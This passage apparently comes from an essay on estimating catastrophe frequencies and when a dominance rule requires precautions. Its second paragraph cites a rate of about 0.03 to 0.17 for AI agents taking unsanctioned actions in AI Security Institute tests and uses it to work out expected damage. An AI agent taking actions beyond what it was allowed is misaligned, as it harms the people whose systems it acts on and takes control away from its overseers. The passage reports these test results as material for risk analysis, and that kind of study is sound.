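Raising the lower limit is harder. Nobody could use a record that included a human extinction, so the evidence would have to come from a theory reliable enough to supply a frequency, as physics does for asteroids, or from a good reason to exclude the zero-event classes. Without one of these, dominance will never require a costly precaution against extinction before it is too late.

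The frequencies are more useful for lesser harms. For unsanctioned actions by agents in the AI Security Institute's tests, the interval was about 0.03 to 0.17. If each run with such an action did 100 units of damage, the expected damage would be about 3 to 17 units per run, and dominance would require any fully effective precaution that cost less than 3.
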